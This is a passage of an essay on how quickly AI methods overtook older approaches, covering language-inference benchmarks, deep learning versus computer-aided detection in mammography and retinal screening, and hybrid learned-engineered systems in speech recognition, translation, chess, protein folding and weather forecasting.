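None of the leading models could solve such examples when HANS appeared, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). Fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. Only half the examples are entailments, so their accuracy was at most 55.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This may partly be a failure of fine-tuning, because training on MultiNLI does little to correct a shortcut that usually works there. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) supports that explanation, since a different training signal improved HANS accuracy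 in LLaMA and Qwen models, mostly on the examples that are not entailments.

Artifacts are less of a concern in GLUE's own diagnostic set, where classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did no better than chance. The set contains sentence pairs written to test things like negation and quantifiers. In mid-2019, the best system scored 0.42 on it and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though systems had by then passed people on the main benchmark.

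Later tests were harder by design. SuperGLUE excluded tasks that BERT already did well, so the rapid progress there is decent evidence that the gains weren't limited to the quirks of GLUE. For Adversarial NLI, writers tried to fool increasingly strong models over three rounds, and other people checked the examples that succeeded. A low score on such a test is partly due to selecting examples that a model got wrong, but improvement is harder to attribute to old shortcuts.

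### Whether language understanding was lagging

The transformer reached language understanding about a year after it succeeded in translation, a closely related field that often shared researchers and methods. Self-attention had already appeared in reading comprehension and inference systems, usually alongside recurrent networks. Many people were working on these tasks, so neglect probably doesn't explain the earlier pace of progress. The transformer took longer to reach more distant fields such as vision and biology.

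The case for a lag is stronger for pretraining. Vision researchers were fine-tuning ImageNet networks by 2013, and Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained LSTMs on raw text and then fine-tuned them in 2015. Radford and colleagues' pretrained LSTM did nearly as well as the older designs with ELMo, so researchers might have achieved part of the gain two or three years earlier by training on more text with more computation. But a one-layer LSTM from 2018 is weak evidence of what researchers could have trained in 2015, and training a transformer to predict hidden words was a new combination rather than an existing method that researchers had yet to adopt.

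## Deep learning replacing computer-aided detection in medical images

Software for reading medical images relied on hand-designed features for a few years longer than software for ordinary photographs did. Most American clinics were using such software for mammography (breast X-rays) by 2008, although large studies found that it did not help. Convolutional networks began to outperform the older software in medical imaging around 2016. They improved results greatly on some sets of test images and less on mammograms, and convincing evidence from real screening programmes came several years later.

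### How the older software worked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on an image for a radiologist to check. On mammograms, it looks for masses (lumps of tissue) and microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). Programmers described masses by properties such as shape, margin and contrast, and microcalcifications by their size, number and distribution. Masses are harder for radiologists to detect than microcalcifications because they resemble normal tissue, according to *Methods Used in Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Cancer Detection Using Mammograms*.

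AuntMinnieEurope's *New neural network outperforms CAD for mammography* (2016) describes a late and elaborate Dutch system for finding masses, which worked in four steps:

1. Search: the program calculated five measures across the image. Two responded to the centre of a lump, two to spiculation (lines radiating from a lump, a typical sign of cancer), and one recorded the size of the best match.
2. Outline: it traced a boundary around each suspicious spot.
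3. Measurement: it calculated 74 features of the spot, covering contrast, texture, geometry and the surrounding breast.
4. Classification: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turned the features into a score.

Like the older systems for photographs, the program learned only how to weigh features that people had chosen. Commercial products used similar features. ImageChecker, a widely used one, measured spiculation, shape, contrast and texture (Worthy, 2010). The best hand-engineered systems found about 90% of masses while making one false mark per image. A screening examination normally has four images, so a radiologist could expect several false marks on a healthy woman's images.

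The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets. By 2001, radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that the share had reached 74% by 2008.

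### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A program that gives each image a suspicion score can trade one for the other by moving the threshold for flagging.

Suppose a program scores four mammograms with cancer at 90, 70, 55 and 40, and five healthy ones at 60, 50, 30, 20 and 10.

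| Flag scores of at least | Cancers flagged | Healthy flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 80% |
| 40 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. Here the image with cancer scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

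A test with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms in screening, because cancer is rare. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a test with 90% specificity flags about 100 healthy women while finding at most 5 cancers.

### Two large studies of CAD in practice

Researchers at the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links American mammography records to cancer registries, examined CAD in 2007 and again in 2015. The 2007 study covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. The 2015 study covered digital mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009.

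| | Before CAD (2007 study) | After CAD (2007 study) | Without CAD (2015 study) | With CAD (2015 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the first study, the fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by 20%. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers attributed the problem to the number of marks, since radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false ones for every mark on a real cancer.

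The second study tested whether newer equipment and more practice had helped, and found no improvement on any measure. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it, although the margin of error was wide. By then CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

Neither study assigned women to CAD at random. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, where two readers normally check each mammogram, and its results were more favourable to CAD. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, but the share of women recalled for more tests was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two readers. So CAD may have been able to replace the second reader. American radiologists typically read alone and already recalled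 about 10% of women, so CAD's false marks could perhaps do more harm there.

### The first results with deep learning

The clearest early success was in detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a convolutional network on 128,175 retinal photographs. They paid 54 eye doctors to grade the photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. The network, Inception-v3, was designed to label ordinary photographs. They started from weights learned on ImageNet, which sped up training and improved the results.

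On 9,963 new images from American screening sites, the network had an AUC of 0.991. At a threshold chosen for high specificity, it identified 90.3% of the cases that needed a specialist and cleared 98.1% of the others. On 1,748 images from French hospitals, the AUC was 0.990. The majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists counted as the correct answer, so the test could show that the network matched the panel but not that it was better.

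Similar results followed quickly. In 2017, a Stanford team adapted Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify photographs of skin lesions. Entrants in CAMELYON16, a public contest, wrote programs to search microscope slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread there. In 2019, a study compared Transpara, a commercial convolutional network for mammography, with the recorded judgements of 101 radiologists.

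| Task | Training data | Test data | AUC of software | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 129,450 images | 376 images, in three tests | 0.91 to 0.96 | 21 dermatologists, most of them less accurate |
| Lymph-node slides | 270 slides | 129 slides | 0.994 (best entry) | 0.810 for 11 pathologists in a hurry, 0.966 for one with no time limit |
| Mammograms | About 189,000 images | 2,652 examinations | 0.840 | 0.814 on average |

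The LUNA16 contest used 888 lung CT scans containing 1,186 nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Because CT scans are three-dimensional, entrants generally built networks specifically for the task instead of reusing ones trained on photographs. The leading entries used convolutional networks, and a combination of several systems found over 95% of the nodules with less than one false mark per scan. Four experts reviewed the best system's supposed errors and found that some were nodules the original annotators had missed. The contest did not include a head-to-head test against radiologists.

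### How much the new method added

Measuring how much deep learning improved on the older software requires testing both on the same images, not just comparing programs with doctors. This has been done for diabetic retinopathy. *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues, 2013) reported an AUC of 0.937 for the hand-engineered Iowa Detection Program. *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (2016) tested a version with deep-learning components on the same French images, against the same specialists' verdicts, and the AUC rose to 0.980. Sensitivity stayed near 97%, while specificity rose from 59% to 87%, so the share of healthy patients with a false alarm fell from 41% to 13%.

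That looks like a real catch-up jump, but without a series of earlier scores on those images, nobody can say how many years early it came. The new version may also have benefited from more training images. Gulshan and colleagues certainly had that advantage, since few groups could have paid for so many gradings.

The jump was smaller in mammography. *Large scale deep learning for computer aided detection of mammographic lesions* (Kooi, Litjens and colleagues, 2017) compared a convolutional network with the Dutch system described above. Both were trained on the same set of about 45,000 images, and both judged spots proposed by the same initial search. The test set had 18,180 images from 2,064 patients. The network did better at low sensitivity and about equally well at high sensitivity, where a screening tool usually has to work. Adding hand-designed features for location and context still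 improved the network. Because both programs learned from the same images, the result suggests that much of the later progress in mammography needed more data as well as the new method. Kooi expected more examples to help.

### Whether the software had overtaken doctors

Most of the early comparisons were retrospective, meaning the software and the doctors judged old images. The conditions often handicapped the doctors. Dermatologists in the Stanford test saw a photograph but couldn't examine the patient. The pathologists in CAMELYON16 had about two hours for 129 slides, less than a minute each. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, took around 30 hours and came much closer to the best program but still did worse. In mammogram comparisons, the software could also be at a disadvantage, since Transpara didn't use the earlier mammograms that radiologists use to spot changes.

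Radiologists also seem to do worse in such tests than in their normal work. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of sixteen studies. When radiologists read a test set of standard mammograms, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. When the comparison used radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in screening programmes, the two were about equal. Test sets contain far more cancers than a normal day's work, and radiologists know that their answers won't affect anyone. But using the original decisions biases the comparison in favour of radiologists, because a woman normally has a biopsy only if they recall her.

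Networks also had difficulty with images from new hospitals. In 2018, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the images from one training hospital and 1% of those from the other, so the network could score well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from. Language models learned similar shortcuts from annotators' habits.

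Mammography software has worked better outside the country where it was trained. In 2020 Google and DeepMind compared a system's readings of American women's mammograms with radiologists' past decisions. The system's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its false-negative rate was 9.4 points lower. A version trained only on British mammograms still beat the American radiologists, by 3.5 and 8.1 points. American radiologists read mammograms alone, and the system's advantage over British first readers was much smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points.

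Accuracy may have levelled off since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a 2026 study using Norwegian mammograms, compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore brought the software's results closer to the radiologists' but did not improve its detection of cancers they had missed. The newer version's AUC of 0.928 was also nearly identical to those of three other systems on Norwegian data.

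### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from actual screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the Transpara software marked suspicious spots and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

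*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that the reading workload fell by 44% without a significant rise in false positives.

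Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better test: if screening catches dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should surface before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
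|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer, a medical news site, reported this as a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed in the following years. The trial can't support that, because the interval-cancer result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. It was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and it did so, though not by much.

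The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the extra detections alone account for about two-thirds of it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. How much women benefit depends on how the extra cancers would have progressed if screening had missed them. Most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is encouraging, and sensitivity did not rise for in-situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

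MASAI had no group using the older software. The nearest comparison is the 2008 English trial, in which one reader with CAD found as many cancers as two readers. In MASAI, screening with deep learning, which mostly used a single reader, found 29% more cancers than two readers did. The trials differ in country, equipment and the use of a second reader for high-risk cases, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that deep learning made the software considerably more useful.

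### Slower change in the clinic

Hospitals adopted deep learning well after the jump in test scores. In 2018, the FDA authorised a descendant of the Iowa program as the first AI system to diagnose retinopathy without a doctor reading the image. In the trial that supported the decision, its sensitivity was 87%, ten percentage points lower than on the French images.

The incentives to use AI in breast screening differ between countries. Many European programmes pay two radiologists to read every mammogram and struggle to recruit enough of them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this shortage in Germany, where radiologists have used AI in routine screening. Software that safely replaces some second readings saves these programmes money. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram,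 so the software is an added cost unless an insurer pays for it, as Medicare did for CAD.

Hospitals are still working out how to combine software and radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI worked as an independent third reader and could send a case for discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement worked better than two radiologists alone, but it saves no reading time.

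England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it stays on schedule, recruitment will finish about thirteen years after the first strong test results in retinopathy.

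## Systems that combine learned and hand-engineered parts

Few of the changes described so far replaced an entire engineered system with a learned one. R-CNN kept an engineered search for regions, and AlphaGo used its networks within an existing tree search method. In many fields, researchers first replace one engineered component with a learned one and keep the rest. They may later train a single network to do the whole task.

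In theory, the hybrid stage should break one big jump into smaller ones. In the earlier example of a catch-up jump, with rates of 10 and 30 points a year and a five-year delay, the record jumped by ten years of past progress. If somebody builds a hybrid after two years that captures half of the general method's advantage, the record jumps by 20 points, rises by 20 a year for three years, and jumps by another 50 when the full method arrives. At the original rate, these jumps equal two and five years of progress, both well below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

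### Speech recognition

Traditional speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each representing part of a speech sound. They cut the audio into short frames and described each frame with a few dozen hand-designed measurements. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which adds up many bell curves, estimated how well each state fitted each frame. The recognisers then searched for the most likely words, using a pronunciation dictionary and a separate model of which words tend to follow one another.

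Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe how four research groups replaced only the GMM. Their networks looked at several neighbouring frames, often eleven, and gave the probability of each state given the audio. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state. By Bayes' rule:

P(audio | state) = P(state | audio) × P(audio) / P(state)

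P(audio) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 40% and an "s" sound 20%, but half of all frames are silence and only 2% are "s". The scaled scores are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for silence and 0.2/0.02 = 10 for "s", so this frame is much better evidence for "s" than for silence.

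Nobody had labelled thousands of hours of speech frame by frame, so the researchers also used the old GMM system to work out which state each frame belonged to, and trained the network on those labels. A more accurate GMM system produced a more accurate network.

The standard measure is the word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, Hinton and colleagues report these rates for one test set:

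| Acoustic model | Hours of training speech | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 309 | 23.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 26.0 |
| Same, with five extra frames on each side | 309 | 22.4 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 17.1 |
| Same, with updated labels and fewer weights | 309 | 16.1 |
| GMM adapted to each speaker, several systems combined | 2,000 | 17.1 |

With the same training data, the final network cut errors by about a third. But it beat the elaborate GMM system in the last row by only one point, so the record error rate fell by far less than a third. At first, the network mainly offered similar accuracy from a simpler system trained on less than a sixth of the speech. Gains elsewhere varied. Google's error rate on voice input fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the GMM had more training data, while IBM's on broadcast news fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

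The second row of the table also helps explain the timing. Researchers had put neural networks with one hidden layer into HMMs two decades earlier, but the benefits were too small to displace GMMs. Hinton and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and training methods of the time. Speech recognition systems could therefore use networks all along, but networks replaced the engineered component when deeper ones became practical.

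Over a longer period, the change looks even less abrupt. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives Switchboard error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015. The error rate more than halved in the first five years, without deep learning, and more than halved again over the next fifteen. Much of the second drop came during the hybrid stage, as researchers enlarged the networks and combined several designs. A Microsoft hybrid reached 5.8% in 2016. The company measured professional transcribers at 5.9% that year, although IBM had put the human rate at about 4%.

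End-to-end systems, in which one network turns audio directly into text, overtook the hybrids gradually. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) compares an end-to-end system from Google with the company's conventional one. The end-to-end system had an error rate of 5.6% against 6.7% on voice search, and 4.1% against 5.0% on dictation. Its main model was also 18 times smaller, though both systems still rescored their output with the same kind of separate 80-gigabyte model. *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) describes an end-to-end system that only matched the best hybrid's 3.5% error rate on readings from the Wall Street Journal. On a harder set of audiobook recordings, the paper lists error rates of 8.6% for a hybrid and 12.8% for an earlier end-to-end system.

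According to Li's *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), end-to-end models led most benchmarks, but a large share of commercial systems still used hybrids because engineers had spent decades tuning them for practical demands other than accuracy. In 2023, *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, called the end-to-end approach the prominent one and put the total reduction in errors from deep learning at more than 50%. In March 2026, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) listed no traditional HMM among the decoder types of its open-source models. Some of these decoders are language models pretrained on text, so the knowledge of which words follow one another again comes from a separately trained component, though now a general-purpose one.

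### Machine translation

Phrase-based translation systems learned millions of short phrases and their likely translations from texts that people had translated. For each sentence, the program assembled many candidate translations and scored them by a weighted sum of measures that people had designed, such as how reliable each phrase pair was, how fluent the result sounded and how far phrases had moved from their original order. The program learned how much weight to give each measure.

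Neural networks were first added to translation systems to help score candidate translations. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google took the 1,000 best candidates from a phrase-based system for each sentence and averaged its scores with those of several LSTMs. This method is easy to add to an existing system, but the networks can only choose among translations that the existing system has produced. The results below are for English to French on a standard 2014 test. The BLEU score, out of 100, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

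| Year | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| 2014 | LSTMs alone | 34.8 |
| 2014 | Baseline rescored by LSTMs | 36.5 |
| 2014 | Best phrase-based system | 37.0 |
| 2014 | LSTMs with a fix for rare words | 37.5 |
| 2016 | Google's neural system, several networks combined | 41.2 |

The hybrid stage on this test was very short, because fully neural translation narrowly took the record in the same year. The research record rose by another four points over the next two years.

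A hybrid stage can make progress in research more gradual while the products people use still improve suddenly. Google Translate kept its phrase-based system until late 2016, then replaced it outright for eight language pairs. On a scale from 0 to 6, raters gave the old English-to-French system 4.93, the new one 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the change closed about 64% of the gap with human translators. For English to Chinese, it closed about 59%. Google announced that this single step had improved the service more than the previous ten years combined. It published no yearly figures to support this, but the claim is plausible because the product had skipped the intermediate stages.

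The engineered, phrase-based system kept its advantage where translated text was scarce. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested this in 2017 by training English-to-Spanish systems on different amounts of text. With 400,000 words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural system scored 1.6. The neural system did not overtake it until around 15 million words.

### Stockfish and its small network

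Chess is the clearest case of a hybrid that has lasted. Stockfish, a free, traditional engine developed by volunteers, uses alpha-beta search and had a hand-written evaluation function until 2020. In December 2017, AlphaZero showed that a program could do without either. It beat an older version of Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, although critics objected to the match's hardware and settings.

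In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced only its evaluation function with a neural network. They used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu had invented for the Japanese game shogi. An ordinary network would have been far too slow for Stockfish, which evaluated about 100 million positions a second. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, evaluates about 40,000 a second.

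cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how NNUE avoids most of the work. The network looks at the board from the viewpoint of each king. Each viewpoint has 41,024 inputs, nearly all of them zero, and an input equals 1 when a particular combination is on the board, such as "my king on e1 and my knight on g1". The first layer adds up the weights of the active inputs to get 256 numbers for each king:

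*h* = *b* + sum of *w*(*f*) over all active inputs *f*

Here *b* is a fixed list of 256 numbers, and *w*(*f*) is the list of 256 weights for input *f*. If the knight moves from g1 to f3, only two inputs change, so the program can update the old result:

new *h* = old *h* − *w*(king e1, knight g1) + *w*(king e1, knight f3)

The program keeps a list of numbers for each king. A capture changes three inputs, so updating a list takes three steps. Adding up all the active inputs from scratch would take up to 30 steps, and an ordinary matrix multiplication would take 41,024. The program rebuilds a king's list only when that king moves. Three much smaller layers then turn the two lists into a single score. The network still halved the search speed, to about 50 million positions a second, but its evaluations were so much more accurate that the program became stronger.

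As in speech recognition, the old component produced the training data for its replacement. Stockfish searched millions of positions with its hand-written evaluation, and the network learned to predict the resulting scores without the search. A network trained this way can evaluate positions better than the hand-written evaluation, because each score includes what the search found several moves ahead.

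The gain was modest by historical standards. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 test games in which the new version led the old by 93 Elo, an expected score of 63%. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers puts the first release with the network about 130 Elo above the previous one, which was less than eight months old. At 50 Elo a year, a gain of 130 points would take 2.6 years, so the release was about two years ahead of that pace.

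That rate comes from two quite different series. Grace's average covers four decades, and hardware produced perhaps half of the gain. *How much has discovery accelerated?* tracks Stockfish's development versions on one fixed machine, so the gain it measures comes from software alone. It finds a gain of about 675 Elo from 2013 to 2026, or 52 a year, with no sign of acceleration during that period. AI agents collected these data, which probably still contain mistakes, according to the page. The comparison suggests that software progress has sped up since Grace's period, but the two scales may not be comparable, because testing engines against related ones can inflate the differences between them.

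At 50 Elo a year, a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress would be a jump of about 500 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. The series ends before chess engines adopted NNUE, a neural-network evaluation method, but including it would not have changed the result.

The network's advantage kept growing after Stockfish adopted it. Stockfish's developers now train it on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network has scored, so the program benefits from the fully learned approach without running such a large network during play. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation inside the new one for a while because it was faster in lopsided positions. By August 2023 it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. The developers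 then deleted it, which removed roughly a quarter of the program's code. The tests in Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* show a loss of only about 2 Elo. The network's lead had therefore grown by around 157 points in three years, or 52 a year, so the general method continued progress at almost exactly the long-run rate.

The chess engine Stockfish still uses search. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than its predecessor, and its developers report that it consistently finishes first in engine championships.

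### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for fifty years. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts near their true positions.

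DeepMind's first AlphaFold, at CASP13 in 2018, was a two-stage hybrid. A convolutional network compared the protein with related sequences from other species to estimate how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be. The comparison helped because when two positions in the chain touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other. A separate program then turned the distance estimates into a scoring function and adjusted the angles of the chain to fit them as closely as possible.

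Other groups came up with the idea of inferring contacts from paired mutations, and some were already using deep networks to do it. AlphaFold predicted distances instead of just contacts, and did so more accurately. By a common standard, it got the overall fold right for 24 of 43 parts of proteins that had no known structure to copy from, while the next best team got 14 right. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, which would put the result roughly two years early.

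AlphaFold 2, which competed at CASP14 in 2020, replaced both stages with a network that predicts three-dimensional coordinates from the related sequences. In the first version, DeepMind could not use errors in the final shape to train the distance network, because a separate folding program produced that shape. DeepMind trained all the parts of the second version together, based on how closely the final shape matched the measured one. The network uses attention, as transformers do, and refines its prediction by feeding it back in several times.

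For the hardest proteins in the contest, the best team's median score was around 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016, then rose to just under 60 in 2018 and to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The hybrid stage split the jump in two, and the second part was larger. Either step could count as a discontinuity of more than ten years when compared with the nearly flat scores of the previous decade, but the second came only about a year early if the 2018 gain alone is taken as the trend. The flat decade is a poor baseline because the proteins in the contest also got harder.

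Even AlphaFold 2 relies on conventional software to find related sequences. In 2022, Meta's ESMFold replaced that search with a language model trained on protein sequences. It was much faster, but less accurate for proteins on which the search works well.

### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather forecast has two main steps. Data assimilation estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining the latest observations with a recent short-range forecast. A physical model then divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move between them.

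Learned models have replaced the second step. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It feeds each prediction back in and produces a ten-day forecast after 40 rounds, in less than a minute on one specialised chip. It had a lower error than the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

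GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running its assimilation system and physical model over old observations. Each new forecast also starts from a conventional system's estimate of the current weather. GraphCast therefore outperformed the physical model at predicting data that the physical model had helped produce.

The size of the jump is easiest to estimate from Pangu-Weather, a similar model by Huawei. Its forecasts were typically as accurate as ECMWF physical forecasts that looked 10 to 15 hours less far ahead. Physical forecasts had been gaining about one day of range per decade at the same accuracy, so this gain equals roughly four to six years of progress. That is a large step for weather forecasting, where progress had been steady, but only about half of a ten-year discontinuity.

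In February 2025, ECMWF put its own learned model, the AIFS, into operation alongside its physical model. The centre reported that the AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July with similar gains. Both versions use a coarser grid than the physical model. Models trained to minimise average error also tend to blur small features and underestimate the strength of storms, because a blurred forecast has a lower average error than a sharp one that puts the storm in the wrong place. The ensemble version reduces this problem by training with a score that rewards a realistic spread of outcomes.

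Researchers have also started using neural networks for the first step. Aardvark Weather, published in 2025, goes from raw observations to forecasts with neural networks alone. On a coarse grid, it was competitive with the American physical model for many variables. But its developers trained it on ERA5, so it still depended on a physical model for its training data.

### When the engineered part survives

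Networks may first replace whichever component is easiest to swap. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that they replace the weakest component first. Networks replaced GMMs even though Hinton and colleagues considered GMMs so successful that any new method would struggle to beat them. But a GMM had a narrow job, and the old system could produce unlimited examples of it. The same was true of Stockfish's evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number.

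The hybrid stage was temporary in speech and translation, and AlphaFold's separate folding program lasted only one contest. Researchers in each field had many examples of inputs paired with final answers, such as recordings with transcripts. They could therefore train the whole system on the result they wanted, without losing information between components. Where such examples were scarce, as in Koehn and Knowles's smallest test, the engineered design remained better.

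Stockfish's search has lasted for a different reason. The rules of chess let a program work out the consequences of a move exactly and with very little computation, while a network can only approximate them. Given the same computing time, a small network with a huge search has so far done better than a large network with a small search. Hardware that runs large networks faster could change this.

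The future of hybrid systems in weather forecasting is harder to predict. No complete record of the atmosphere exists, so learned models depend on a reconstruction that needs physics to fill the gaps between observations. This arrangement has been in operation for less than two years, and it will also prove temporary if networks learn to fill those gaps well from observations alone.

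## How long methods take to spread between fields

Yann LeCun and colleagues published an early convolutional network in 1989. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest 23 years later, in 2012, and four years after that a related network matched eye doctors at finding diabetic damage in retinal photographs. Only the years in which a method would already have worked in the lagging field add to a catch-up jump, and they can be a small part of the total time the method takes to spread.

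### Three clocks

The time from a method's invention to its common use in another field has three parts. The first lasts from invention to the method's first clear success. The second, the transfer lag, lasts from that success to the first success in the other field. The third lasts from then until the method is in common use there.

How long convolutional networks took to spread depends mainly on what counts as their first success. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says banks were using LeCun's networks to process cheques by the mid-1990s. At one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

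| Clock | If AlexNet was the first success | If cheque reading was the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to first success | 1989 to 2012: 23 years | 1989 to mid-1990s: about 6 years |
| First success to first win elsewhere | 2012 to 2016 (retinal photographs): 4 years | Mid-1990s to 2012 (ordinary photographs): about 17 years |
| That win to common use | 2016 onwards: still under way | 2012 to 2013: about 1 year |

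Both columns are defensible, but they differ on whether 2012 began a quick spread or ended a long lag. The third clock also needs a threshold for common use. Most entries in ImageNet's 2013 labelling contest used convolutional networks, so researchers on that task adopted them in about a year. In medicine, England began its large trial of AI in breast screening only in November 2026.

### Transfer lags for three methods

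The next table measures each lag from the success that made the method famous. Lags are rounded to the nearest half-year where the months are known.

| Method and first success | New field | First clear win | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search (Go, 2006) | General game playing | 2007 | 1 |
| | Planning chemical syntheses | February 2017 | About 11 |
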